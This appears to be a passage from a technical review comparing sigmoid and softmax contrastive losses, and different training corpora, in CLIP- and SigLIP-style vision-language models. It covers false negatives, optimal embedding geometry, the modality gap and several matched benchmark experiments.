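The hardest mismatches have the most influence on training under both losses. Zhai's team tested this for the sigmoid loss by training with a frozen, pretrained image encoder and leaving out most mismatches. Keeping only the hardest ones almost preserved accuracy, while keeping only the easiest did not work at all. A model therefore learns to tell a black cat from a grey one mainly from batches that contain both, or something similar.

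The worked example lets us predict, though not measure, how the two losses might differ on such distinctions. The softmax step pulls the image towards one cat caption and pushes it equally away from the other, so what the captions share largely cancels out and the difference between them remains. The sigmoid step also separates the captions, but its stronger push moves the image away from their shared content as well. In batches without a near-duplicate, the sigmoid pull then moves the image back. Softmax might therefore focus the model more on distinguishing details. But the sigmoid loss keeps strengthening a match even after the matching caption scores higher than every other caption in the batch, which might help the model represent details that aren't needed to tell those captions apart. The formulas alone do not show which effect is larger.

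A near-duplicate caption may also correctly describe the image. Training still treats the pair as a mismatch, which makes it a false negative. In *FFF*, Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024) looked for false negatives in a web dataset of about 3 million pairs. Even in batches of 1,000, a CLIP model often scored other captions above an image's own, and many of those captions were accurate. One picture's caption read that a racing driver "steers his car during video game subject", and a higher-scoring caption from another pair described a driver steering his car "during event". The batches used for CLIP and SigLIP are more than 30 times as large, so they probably contain more false negatives per image.

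Suppose another pair in the batch has an exact copy of a photograph's caption, and both captions have a similarity of 0.14 to the photograph. Under softmax, ignoring other captions, each gets a probability of one half. The pull toward one and the push away from the other cancel because they act along the same text vector. Under sigmoid, the pull is 0.12 and the push is 0.88, so the image moves away from a correct caption until the similarity falls to the threshold of 0.12, where the two forces balance. With ten copies in every batch, they would balance at about 0.10.

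SigLIP should therefore give somewhat lower scores to captions that are very common in its corpus, even when they fit the image. This could change zero-shot answers only if the scores of competing labels fell by different amounts. Wrongly paired captions are a separate problem. Zhai's team found the sigmoid loss more robust than the softmax loss when they deliberately corrupted the training data.

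The sigmoid formula also makes false negatives easier to correct, because a developer can set zᵢⱼ to 1 for every accurate caption of an image, while the standard softmax formula allows only one match per image. Bulat's team chose the sigmoid loss for this reason, after using similarity scores to find extra matches and a captioning model to write new captions. *FLAIR* (2024), which describes a model trained with several captions per image, gives the same reason. However, the pseudocode for SigLIP marks only each image's original caption as a match.

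### What the best solutions look like

Another way to compare the losses is to find which arrangements of vectors minimize each one. This comparison assumes that the encoders can place each image and caption anywhere on a sphere.

Early results covered the case where the vectors have at least about as many numbers as there are pairs. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, recount the answer for softmax. Each image vector coincides with its caption's vector, and the N pairs form a simplex, in which every two points are equally far apart. Their similarity is −1/(N − 1). For the sigmoid loss, Lee's team proved that the best arrangement has the form

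uᵢ = (wᵢ, δ) / √(1 + δ²) and vᵢ = (wᵢ, −δ) / √(1 + δ²),

where uᵢ is an image vector, vᵢ is its caption's vector, the wᵢ form a simplex and δ is zero or more. The last coordinate separates images from captions. A matching pair has similarity (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²), which is 1 when δ is zero and approaches −1 as δ grows.

The best δ depends on t. When t is large enough, δ is zero and the solution is the same as for softmax. When t is too small, the many mismatched pairs dominate the loss, and the best solution puts all the images at one point and all the captions at the opposite point. That arrangement would be useless because every caption would fit every image equally badly.

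Real models are far from this case. They have around 1,000 numbers per vector and billions of training pairs, and they learn t and b instead of keeping them fixed. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, analysed the sigmoid loss under these conditions. They proved that it can approach zero when some threshold r and margin m > 0 satisfy

sᵢᵢ ≥ r + m for every match, and sᵢⱼ ≤ r − m for every mismatch.

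Conversely, any solution whose loss approaches zero must satisfy these inequalities, although the margin may shrink to zero. For the loss to approach zero, t has to grow without limit while b stays close to −r·t. The loss then falls roughly as e^(−t·m), so it falls faster with a wider margin. At t = 100, a matching pair exactly at the margin adds 0.31 to the sum if m = 0.01, but only 0.00005 if m = 0.1.

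In such a solution, an image and its caption can have different embeddings. Every matching pair only has to score higher than every mismatched pair, which ensures that the caption nearest to each image is its own.

Bangachev's team found a looser condition for softmax. Each pair i can have its own threshold rᵢ, as long as its similarity sᵢᵢ is at least rᵢ + m and every mismatch involving pair i has a similarity of at most rᵢ − m. Every zero-loss solution for sigmoid therefore also works for softmax, but the reverse is not true, as these invented similarities show.

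| | "a black cat" | "a grey cat" | "summer 2018" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a black cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Photo of a grey cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Photo of a beach | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Each match is the highest value in its row and column. At t = 100, softmax gives every match a probability above 0.999. But no single threshold separates matches from mismatches, because the beach photo's true caption scores 0.10 and the wrong cat captions score 0.20. Further training with the sigmoid loss would raise the first score and lower the others. Scores from a model trained with sigmoid might therefore be easier to compare across images, which would help anyone who searches a collection with a fixed threshold.

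Bangachev's team checked eight released SigLIP models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the category names as captions. The table shows results for three of the models. The margin is half the difference between the values in the two similarity columns.

| SigLIP model and resolution | Numbers per vector | 95% of matches score above | 95% of mismatches score below | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
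| Base, 224 pixels | 768 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Large, 256 pixels | 1,024 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| So400m, 384 pixels | 1,152 | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.014 |

These models come close to having a single threshold, but the calculation leaves out the worst 5% of matches and the worst 5% of mismatches. Each picture has 999 wrong labels, so it omits about 50 mismatches per picture on average, including those that cause errors. For example, one model placed a photograph of an American chameleon closer to "African chameleon" than to its correct name. Models with longer vectors tended to have wider margins, but they were also larger in other ways.

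For one SigLIP 2 model, Bangachev and colleagues report learned values of about 117.8 for t and −12.9 for b. Under the pseudocode's convention, the threshold is a similarity of about 0.11. They give the ratio of b to t as −0.11 because their formula subtracts b.

The theorems describe ideal solutions and do not prove that training finds them. Repeated captions also rule out a loss of exactly zero. If two pairs have the same caption, the sigmoid loss would need that caption's vector to score both above and below the threshold with each of the two images. The softmax loss cannot reach zero either, because neither copy of the caption can get a probability above one half. Web data contains many repeated captions, so in practice training can only partly meet these conflicting targets under either loss.

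### The gap between image and text vectors

In trained models, image vectors occupy one region of the sphere and text vectors another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. The gap is one reason a good match may have a similarity of only 0.14.

The extra coordinate in the formula by Lee and colleagues helps to explain why training tolerates such a gap. Take any set of image and text vectors, shrink them by a factor δ between 0 and 1, and add a last coordinate of √(1 − δ²) to every image and −√(1 − δ²) to every text. Each similarity s then becomes

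δ²·s − (1 − δ²).

The added term is the same for every pair, so it cancels out of the softmax loss, and a change in b can offset it in the sigmoid loss. A larger t can compensate for the factor δ². Two models can therefore have very different gaps and still rank labels identically.

Bangachev's team also proved that a gap must exist if every match has a positive similarity, every mismatch has a negative one, and there are at least two more pairs than d, the number of values in each vector. Under these conditions, some direction h has a positive similarity with every image and can be built as a positive mixture of at most d image vectors. Any caption that belongs to none of those d or fewer images has a negative similarity with each of them, and so with h. A flat boundary perpendicular to h therefore has all the images on one side and all but at most d captions on the other. With 10 billion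 pairs and 1,000 values per vector, at most one caption in 10 million could be on the same side as the images.

The same proof applies to softmax when the signs are as described. But the SigLIP models in the table do not fully meet that condition, since more than 5% of their mismatched pairs have positive similarities. All eight models still had a perfect boundary between images and texts, so the theorem does not fully explain the gap.

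*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists competing explanations from earlier research: the random starting weights, the loss itself, mismatched training pairs, the temperature, too little training, and captions that contain less information than their images. Mager and colleagues tested whether the softmax loss could create a gap without most of these causes. They gave two small image encoders the same architecture and starting weights, then fed each a differently altered version of the same handwritten digit. At t = 100 the encoders' outputs overlapped at the start but separated almost immediately, so a gap doesn't require differences between images and language. In their analysis, the loss creates the gap only at low temperatures (high values of t). This fits the calculation above, because a high t makes the shrinkage by δ² easy to offset.

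*The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) argues that the gap arises because the many mismatches together push harder than the single match pulls. For softmax this can't be the whole explanation, since the pushes on an image add up to exactly the pull. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that the starting weights and the training process together produce a gap. Mager's experiment is consistent with this proof, but it shows that the two encoders don't have to start apart.

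The gap appears with both losses. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, studied it in two CLIP models, two OpenCLIP models, a SigLIP model and a SigLIP 2 model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a small number of features. Features active for both images and texts carried the information that matches one to the other. Features active for only one of the two accounted for the gap, and removing them closed it without harming performance.

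Cruder changes have less predictable results. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* reports that moving all the text vectors towards the images sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) notes that a smaller gap does not always improve results. The size of a model's gap is therefore a poor guide to which features are salient for it. The gap may still matter for robustness, as the first paper links it to failures such as a new caption template changing the label CLIP predicts.

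### The training loss and the scoring rule

People can turn a model's similarities into scores using a different function from the one in its training loss. Mantini and Shah (2026) note in *BiCLIP* that users of SigLIP typically apply a softmax to the candidate labels, as with CLIP. The offset b then has no effect, because it is the same for every label and cancels out.

Suppose a user gives SigLIP a photograph of a bicycle and only two captions, "a cat" and "a dog", with similarities of 0.03 and 0.02. With t = 100 and b = −12, softmax and sigmoid give very different probabilities.

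| Label | Softmax over the two labels | Sigmoid for each label |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 73% | 0.012% |
| a dog | 27% | 0.005% |

The sigmoid scores show that neither label fits. Unlike the softmax scores, they would stay the same if the user added "a bicycle" to the list. A sigmoid score still depends on the wording of its own label, and it is only as reliable as the learned threshold.

CLIP has no learned offset, so it has no equivalent built-in threshold. A user can choose a cut-off for its similarities, but one cut-off may not suit all images. Mantini and Shah tested CLIP on textures and found that the angles between image and text vectors for correct labels overlapped heavily with those for incorrect labels (0.539, where 1 means identical distributions). This is compatible with the looser softmax condition, but textures are also hard to tell apart, and the test did not isolate the effect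 of the loss.

In *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026) used CLIP and OpenCLIP to score 743 works by named artists in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They applied a softmax to pairs of opposing prompts about whether a work was a masterpiece, how good it was and how influential it was. A work's score can therefore rise either because the favourable prompt fits better or because the unfavourable one fits worse. Women's works averaged −0.0067 with CLIP and 0.0171 with OpenCLIP, while men's averaged −0.0035 and 0.0237. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues warn that the measure is too coarse to prove the models fair.

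In zero-shot classification, applying a sigmoid instead of a softmax to the same similarity scores changes the percentages but not the top label, because both rank labels by similarity.

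## Direct tests of the two losses on the same data

The formulas show how the two losses could lead to different models, but not how much the models differ in practice. The main matched comparison is still the one Zhai and colleagues made at Google in 2023. Other teams have since trained models with each loss on smaller public datasets and on chest X-rays. Nearly all of these tests measured overall performance, so they are better evidence of which loss trains a better model than of which features become salient.

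### Google's comparison on WebLI

Zhai's team trained pairs of models on English captions from WebLI. Each model had a ViT-B/16 image encoder and a text encoder of matching size. The team used images of 224 by 224 pixels and cut captions off after 16 tokens. They repeated the comparison at several batch sizes. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Batch size (thousands) | Sigmoid, 3 billion examples | Softmax, 3 billion examples | Sigmoid, 9 billion examples | Softmax, 9 billion examples |
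|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.5 | 47.7 | – | – |
| 1 | 57.3 | 53.2 | – | – |
| 2 | 62.1 | 59.3 | – | – |
| 4 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| 8 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 69.4 |
| 16 | – | – | 72.3 | 71.7 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| 98 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| 307 | – | – | 71.6 | 72.6 |

In the longer runs, sigmoid was ahead by 1.8 points at a batch size of 4,000, and its lead shrank as the batches grew. Sigmoid reached its best result, 73.4%, at a batch size of 32,000, while softmax reached its best, 73.2%, at 98,000. A batch size of 307,000 hurt both losses, sigmoid more than softmax.

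The 0.2-point gap between the best results could be due to variation between runs. When Zhai's team repeated the 3-billion-example run five times at a batch size of 32,000, sigmoid averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2, and softmax averaged 69.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1. That variation is much too small to explain the leads of one to four points at small batch sizes.

The choice of loss can also affect a model indirectly, because the sigmoid loss needs less memory. On four of Google's TPU chips, the team could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with sigmoid but only 2,048 with softmax. After 3 billion examples, the sigmoid model scored 65.3% and the softmax model 59.3%. Most of that six-point gap comes from the larger batch, though a developer with fixed hardware might credit all of it to the loss.

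In another experiment, the team computed all the image vectors in advance with a pretrained encoder and trained only the text encoder. After 18 billion examples, sigmoid led 82.2% to 81.2% at a batch size of 2,000 and 84.6% to 84.4% at 32,000. The image vectors were the same under both losses, so these differences must come from the text vectors. So sigmoid can have an advantage at small batch sizes even when the loss doesn't change what the image encoder represents.

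These figures don't show whether the two losses lead to the same mistakes. With accuracies of 73.4% and 73.2% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, one model could be right and the other wrong on as few as 100 pictures, or on as many as 26,700 if they never fail on the same picture. Even a large number would have to be compared with the number for two softmax models with different random starting weights, which would also disagree on some pictures.

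### The same comparison on public datasets

In *NeuCLIP*, Wei, Lin and Yang (2025) used the OpenCLIP code to train models with both losses on five smaller datasets. CC3M and CC12M are public collections of captioned web images, and the other three are subsets of a corpus selected by a data filtering network. They tested each model on the 38 tasks of the DataComp benchmark, which include ImageNet, six variants of it and several retrieval tests. The table shows sigmoid's score minus softmax's, in points.

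| Corpus | Pairs | Batch size | All 38 tasks | ImageNet and variants | Two retrieval tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2.7 million | 1,024 | 0.35 | 1.35 | −0.12 |
| CC12M | 9.2 million | 2,048 | 0.69 | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| DFN-14M | 13.7 million | 4,096 | −0.55 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| DFN-192M | 192 million | 5,120 | −0.32 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| DFN-1B | 1 billion | 5,120 | 0.07 | −0.29 | 0.06 |

All these batch sizes are in the range where sigmoid clearly won on WebLI. In these tests it won clearly only on ImageNet and its variants, and only after training on CC3M or CC12M. On the filtered corpora the gaps were small and went in both directions. So sigmoid's advantage at small batch sizes seems to depend on the corpus or the training settings. Wei and colleagues list one learning rate per corpus, which may have suited one loss better than the other.

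The DFN-14M result suggests that the loss may affect some tasks more than others. The sigmoid model was slightly ahead on the seven ImageNet tests but behind on the average of all 38 tasks. It must have been about 0.75 points behind on average across the 29 tasks that remain after excluding the ImageNet tests and the two retrieval tests. The team trained three models with each loss on this corpus, and the overall averages varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper gives only averages, so it is unclear which of the 29 tasks were responsible.

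The study also helps explain why softmax does worse with small batches. Softmax uses a sum over the batch to estimate a sum over the whole corpus, and a batch of 1,024 captions gives only a rough estimate. FastCLIP keeps a running estimate of the larger sum for each training example, while Wei's own method, NeuCLIP, trains a small network to predict it. Both did better than sigmoid on the 38-task average for every corpus. On CC3M, FastCLIP scored 24.74 and NeuCLIP 25.08, compared with 22.19 for sigmoid and 21.84 for ordinary softmax. Although both methods also change the softmax formula in other small ways, their results suggest that much of softmax's weakness at small batch sizes comes from poor estimates of this sum rather than from ranking captions against each other.

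### Corrupted pairs

Web captions often don't fit their images, so a loss that tolerates wrong pairs could learn different associations from the same corpus. Zhai and colleagues tested this by damaging the training data on purpose. They used smaller encoders than in the main comparison, a batch size of 16,384 and 3.6 billion examples, and they varied how often the damage occurred. There were five kinds:

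- replacing images with random noise
- replacing captions with random tokens
- shuffling some of the pairs in a batch, so that images got other images' captions
- damaging both images and captions
- damaging images and captions and also shuffling pairs

The sigmoid models outperformed the softmax models under all five kinds of damage. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't give the numbers. Sigmoid was probably ahead without any damage too, since it led by 0.6 points at this batch size in the main comparison.

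The formulas don't obviously explain this robustness. Suppose a shuffled photograph has a similarity of 0.02 to its new caption and 0.14 to its real one, which is now paired with another image. With t = 100 and b = −12, both losses pull the photograph towards the wrong caption with a strength of more than 0.999. Softmax also pushes it away from the real caption with a strength of more than 0.999, while sigmoid does so with a strength of 0.88. Sigmoid does slightly less harm here, but we can't tell from one training step how such differences add up over billions of examples.

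The damage in this test was random, so SigLIP's tolerance of it doesn't show that SigLIP would pick up fewer false associations from the web. A stereotype in captions is a consistent pattern, unlike random errors. If captions often use "thug" for pictures of one group of people, a model that learns the connection is fitting its training data correctly, and there is no reason to expect tolerance of random errors to prevent this. Testing whether SigLIP learns fewer such associations would require adding a consistent false association to the corpus and then checking how strongly each model had learned it.

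### Keeping only the hardest mismatches

Zhai's team found that sigmoid training works almost as well with only the hardest mismatches, but does not work with only the easiest. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million mismatches, and the team removed progressively more of them until only 1.6 remained for every match. Accuracy fell when they removed mismatches at random. Training longer on the hardest ones, to make up for the smaller number of pairs, improved accuracy slightly.

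If a model learns fine distinctions mostly from the few captions in a batch that nearly fit an image, it should learn more of them from a corpus with many similar but carefully distinguished captions, such as car listings.

False negatives, which are captions labelled as mismatches that actually fit the image, tend to be among the hardest mismatches because a good model scores them highly. Keeping the hardest mismatches must therefore have kept many false negatives, but accuracy barely fell.

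The team ran the experiment only with sigmoid, so it doesn't show that sigmoid and softmax differ in any of this. The softmax loss also concentrates on captions that score close to the true one. The image encoder was frozen, so only the text vectors could change. The main outcome was again ImageNet accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the model became more sensitive to colour or to anything else in particular.

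### Chest X-rays, where many captions fit

False negatives do much more damage when each caption fits a large part of the batch. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, using 60,000 chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. "No lung opacity" is true of most patients, so in a batch of 128 it fitted about 85 X-rays besides its own, and standard training treats all 85 as mismatches.

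With the softmax loss and a batch size of 128, the models first improved at recognising medical findings and then got worse, while the training loss kept falling. Gao and colleagues measured performance by AUC, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Models trained on full reports peaked at 66.1 and ended at 60.1, while those trained on single sentences fell from a peak of 68.2 to 66.5. With a batch size of 1,024, the models learned almost nothing.

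The team then repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, keeping the data, encoders and training schedule the same. Performance again rose and fell at a batch size of 128 and stayed near chance at 1,024.

A short calculation shows why the two losses might fail in the same way. Suppose a caption fits m of the X-rays in a batch equally well, including its own. A model that uses only the medical findings gives all m the same similarity. Under softmax, they have to share the probability, so the caption's own X-ray gets at most 1/m. Under sigmoid, training pulls the caption towards its own X-ray with a strength of 1 − p and pushes it away from each of the other m − 1 with a strength of p. The forces balance when

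1 − p = (m − 1) · p, which gives p = 1/m.

For "No lung opacity" in a batch of 128, m is about 86 and p is about 1.2%. Under either loss, the model can exceed this limit only by finding something that distinguishes one X-ray from the others that fit, such as a marker at the edge of the film. Gao's team derived the softmax limit and argues that such shortcuts cause the decline.

Heatmaps from a softmax model support this explanation. When the text described an enlarged heart, the regions that matched it best shifted during training from the heart to markers and medical devices. The model's score for pointing to the right place fell from a peak of 0.394 to 0.213 by the end of training. This directly measures a change in what was salient, with the same loss formula and data throughout. The study doesn't include heatmaps for the sigmoid models, so we don't know whether those models drifted towards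 the same objects.

To fix the problem, the researchers used a language model to extract the findings from each report, and counted a sentence as a match for every X-ray whose findings agreed with it. Softmax models trained on single sentences then reached an AUC of 75.8 and stayed there. With the same correction, sentence-level sigmoid training also became stable at both batch sizes and did better than a classifier trained directly on labelled findings. In this setting, correcting the matches mattered far more than the choice between softmax and sigmoid.

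The sigmoid runs were only a check on the main results, and Gao's team reports them as curves without exact numbers. X-ray reports are also an extreme case. The team argues that web captions are mostly specific to their own images, which would explain why CLIP and SigLIP can train with batches of 32,000 without failing this way.

### Scores of objects and backgrounds

Of the same-data tests, the one in *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) comes closest to measuring salience. Many vision transformers have a vector for each patch of the picture, plus a class token that gathers information from the patches and becomes the image vector. Schaffer's team treated each patch vector from the second-to-last layer as if it were the final image vector. For a picture of an elephant, they compared every patch with "a photo of a elephant" and checked whether the patches on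 the elephant scored higher on average than those in the background.

Released SigLIP models have no class token, so the team trained its own ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M with the sigmoid loss and OpenCLIP's architecture. In this model, the object scored higher than the background in 22.5% of images. The figure was 5.7% for the nearest softmax model, which Cherti's group had trained on the same corpus for about as many examples, and ranged from 2.0% to 13.8% across all 29 softmax models from that group. Background patches therefore usually score higher with either loss, so the softmax loss cannot be the only cause of this pattern. Most of the ordinary image classifiers the team tested showed the opposite pattern, with the object scoring higher in more than 90% of images.

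The loss might explain the gap between 22.5% and 5.7%, but there are other possible explanations. The sigmoid model used a batch size of about 131,000, larger than in any of the LAION runs, and Schaffer and colleagues chose some optimiser settings to keep its training stable. It was also less accurate, scoring 57.45% on ImageNet compared with 62.94% for the softmax model. Softmax models with less training also tend to have higher figures. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M had 11.5% after 3 billion examples and 3.5% after 34 billion.

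The gap also depends on the layer. In the last layer, the sigmoid model's figure was 14.6%, compared with 15% to 17% for several softmax models. There was only one sigmoid run, and in small models trained on artificial images, changing only the random seed could reverse the pattern.

Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Training compares only the class token with text, not individual patch vectors, so a high-scoring background patch may contribute little to the final score. Some classifiers in the study reached about 90% accuracy even though their background patches scored higher than the object in nearly every image.

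### Results by category or social group

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained models with both losses on the same public corpus and compared them by object category or social bias. It is therefore unknown whether, on the same data, the sigmoid loss makes a model more or less likely to label a face "criminal" or to confuse one kind of bird with another.

A few seemingly suitable public models cannot be used for such a test. Hugging Face's *Model card for ViT-B-32.cc12m-siglip* describes a sigmoid model trained on CC12M, which scored 42.72% on ImageNet. The card compares it with models that also learn to write captions, which scored between 37.05% and 40.0%. It warns that the sigmoid model was not trained as a control for that comparison, and that the gap combines the effects of the optimiser, the batch size and the loss. Increasing only the batch size, from about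 1,000 to 4,096, raised one captioning model's score from 38.37% to 40.0%.

In their study of museum art, Singh and colleagues say a key next step is to test SigLIP on such collections to see whether its loss gives better-calibrated scores for rare kinds of art. Using the released SigLIP model would change the training data as well as the loss. A matched test would need new models like the pairs Wei's team trained, with several runs for each loss so that researchers could tell an effect of the loss from ordinary variation between runs.

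## Direct tests of different corpora under the same loss

OpenAI's CLIP, LAION's OpenCLIP models and MetaCLIP use the same architectures and softmax loss, but each learned from a different corpus. Xu and colleagues tested all three with the same labels and templates. The table gives their results for the ViT-L/14 models, each of which trained on about 400 million pairs and processed about 13 billion examples. The last row is a retrieval score for matching captions to photographs of everyday scenes, and the other rows are percentages correct.

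| Test | OpenAI's corpus | LAION-400M | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects at unusual angles, on varied backgrounds) | 68.9 | 59.7 | 69.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that an older network got wrong) | 70.7 | 46.5 | 66.4 |
| Country where a photograph was taken | 31.9 | 23.0 | 30.9 |
| Aircraft types | 31.3 | 24.7 | 40.4 |
| Car models | 77.8 | 89.5 | 84.7 |
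| Bird species | 63.3 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Textures | 55.3 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Types of scene | 66.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| COCO retrieval | 46.4 | 51.3 | 51.9 |

OpenAI's model beats the LAION-400M model in the first five rows and loses to it in the last five. The same is true at ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results on handwritten digits are poor evidence about the corpus because the gap changes direction with model size. OpenAI's checkpoint leads by 11 points at ViT-B/32, LAION's leads by more than 14 at ViT-B/16, and the two are level at ViT-L/14.

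### What else differs between CLIP and OpenCLIP

Batch size had little effect in the tests by Cherti and colleagues. The number of training examples matters more to the comparison, because the best-known LAION models trained for longer than OpenAI's. A ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 73.1% on ImageNet after 13 billion examples and 75.2% after 34 billion, almost level with OpenAI's 75.5%. Even after the longer run, it scored lower than OpenAI's model on ObjectNet, at 65.5%, and 17 points lower on the more difficult photographs in ImageNet-A, at 53.9%.

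Models trained on LAION retrieve images better than OpenAI's even without the longer training. Cherti's group gave each model a COCO caption and checked whether the right photograph was among the five it scored highest. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 succeeded for 61.1% of captions. The LAION-400M model reached 68.4% after training on 13 billion examples, and the LAION-2B model reached 71.1% after 34 billion.

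Cherti's group tested the image encoders on ImageNet without the text encoders. They froze each image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its vectors, using ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 84.4%, and the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scored 81.8%. This 2.6-point gap is close to the zero-shot gap of 2.8 points, so the image vectors themselves must differ in how well they separate ImageNet's categories.

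The evidence for textures and cars is less direct. The group trained the image encoders further on eight tasks at once, keeping the text vectors fixed. At ViT-B/32, the LAION model's zero-shot lead of 10.5 points on textures disappeared, and both models reached about 79%. Its lead on cars shrank from 19.5 points to 12. Models trained on either corpus could therefore learn textures, but the LAION model classified them better before the extra training.

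### How the gap changes with scale

OpenAI's lead over LAION-400M on ObjectNet grows with model size, from 0.4 points at ViT-B/32 to 3.8 at ViT-B/16 and 9.2 at ViT-L/14. LAION's lead on COCO also grows, from 3.6 points to 4.1 and then 4.9. Comparing only small models would miss much of the difference between the corpora.

Cherti and colleagues described such trends with a power law,

E = β · C^α,

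where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and β and α are constants fitted to the results. A more negative α means that error falls faster. The last two columns below convert each α into the fall in error for ten times the computation.

| Test | α, OpenAI's corpus | α, LAION | Fall in error, OpenAI's corpus | Fall in error, LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.16 | −0.11 | 31% | 22% |
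| Variants of ImageNet | −0.24 | −0.13 | 42% | 26% |
| COCO, finding the image | −0.05 | −0.08 | 11% | 17% |
| Flickr30K, finding the image | −0.10 | −0.19 | 21% | 35% |

Larger models thus gained more in classification from OpenAI's corpus, and more in retrieval from LAION.

The fits for OpenAI's corpus use three vision transformers that differ in size, whereas those for LAION use the best models from a range of model sizes, corpus sizes and training lengths. But the difference on ImageNet remains in a stricter comparison. α is about −0.12 when calculated only from the three LAION-400M models that processed 13 billion examples, still weaker than OpenAI's −0.16. OpenAI's older ResNet models also showed the same pattern as its vision transformers.

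OpenAI's and LAION's models did better on different kinds of picture, which the average over ImageNet variants doesn't show. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 31.5% on ImageNet-A to LAION-400M's 21.7%, but on black-and-white sketches of ImageNet categories it scored 42.3% to LAION's 49.4%. At ViT-L/14 the two were level on sketches. Memorised test pictures probably don't explain LAION's good results on them. Cherti's group found likely copies of 5.15% of the test sketches in LAION-400M, the highest share for any test they checked, but removing those sketches from the test barely changed the score of their ViT-H/14, from 66.57% to 66.59%.

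To explain the split, Cherti's group suggests that OpenAI's way of selecting pairs may have favoured the subjects in ImageNet. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, which was also one of the sources of OpenAI's query list. The group also suggests that LAION's data may be better suited to retrieval because LAION kept only pairs that an earlier CLIP model scored highly.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's selection rule

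MetaCLIP can help test both hypotheses because it selected data from Common Crawl using a reconstruction of OpenAI's query list, without a CLIP filter. Xu and colleagues copied OpenAI's training setup, and repeated runs of their ViT-B/32 varied by only about 0.1 points on ImageNet.

The results support the hypothesis about ImageNet. MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14, trained on a Common Crawl corpus selected with the query list, scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 69.2% on ObjectNet, slightly above OpenAI's model on both and well above LAION's. The results give less support to the hypothesis about retrieval, because MetaCLIP also matched or exceeded LAION on COCO at all three sizes without a CLIP filter. Both corpora may do well on COCO because of something they share, such as captions from Common Crawl, but this is hard to check because OpenAI has not named its sources.

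Another known difference between MetaCLIP and CLIP is that Xu's team blurred faces before training. This might explain why MetaCLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 46.5% at recognising facial expressions, compared with 56.9% for OpenAI's model and 54.3% for LAION's. But scores on that test are very unstable. Five MetaCLIP versions of ViT-B/32, all trained on blurred faces, scored from 23.0% to 42.1%.

### Changing the cap on common words

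The comparisons so far used models from different developers. In a stricter test, Xu's team trained several ViT-B/32 models and changed only the cap on how many pairs each entry in the query list can select. Every model processed the same number of examples. Scores are percentages correct.

| Test | Cap of 15,000 | Cap of 20,000 | Cap of 35,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.5 | 65.5 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
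| Car models | 69.4 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| Bird species | 65.7 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Aircraft types | 25.6 | 26.8 | 28.5 | 19.9 |
| Pet breeds | 88.8 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Types of scene | 64.6 | 63.0 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

Each loosening of the cap raised accuracy on cars and lowered it on birds. Removing the cap altogether raised accuracy by 6.3 points on cars and lowered it by 12.6 on birds, compared with the usual cap of 20,000. We would expect this if photographs of cars are common on the web and those of most bird species are rare. The uncapped corpus had 1.6 billion pairs, four times as many as the capped one, and included all of the capped corpus's bird pictures. The model got worse at birds because the additional pairs were mostly about other things.

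The trade-off appeared again when Xu's team selected from a larger pool. One corpus had a billion pairs and a cap of 20,000, and another had 2.5 billion pairs and a cap of 170,000. At ViT-B/16, the corpus with the stricter cap gave 77.5% on birds and 79.3% on cars, and the other gave 71.4% and 82.9%. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 showed the same pattern, even though the two corpora's averages over 26 tasks were within half a point of each other at all three sizes.

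These experiments also bear on the gap of 19.5 points between OpenAI's and LAION's ViT-B/32 on cars. If we arrange the models by how their data was selected, accuracy rises in steps:

- 59.7% with OpenAI's corpus
- 70.7% with MetaCLIP, which applied a similar rule and cap to Common Crawl
- 77.0% with the same pool and no cap
- 79.2% with LAION-400M, which had no cap but used a CLIP filter.

The cap could thus account for about a third of the gap. More than half of the gap is between OpenAI's corpus and MetaCLIP, which both used the cap. This suggests that the difference comes from the web pages themselves or from details of OpenAI's procedure that were missing from the reconstruction. The division is rough because the corpora compared at each step also differ in size.

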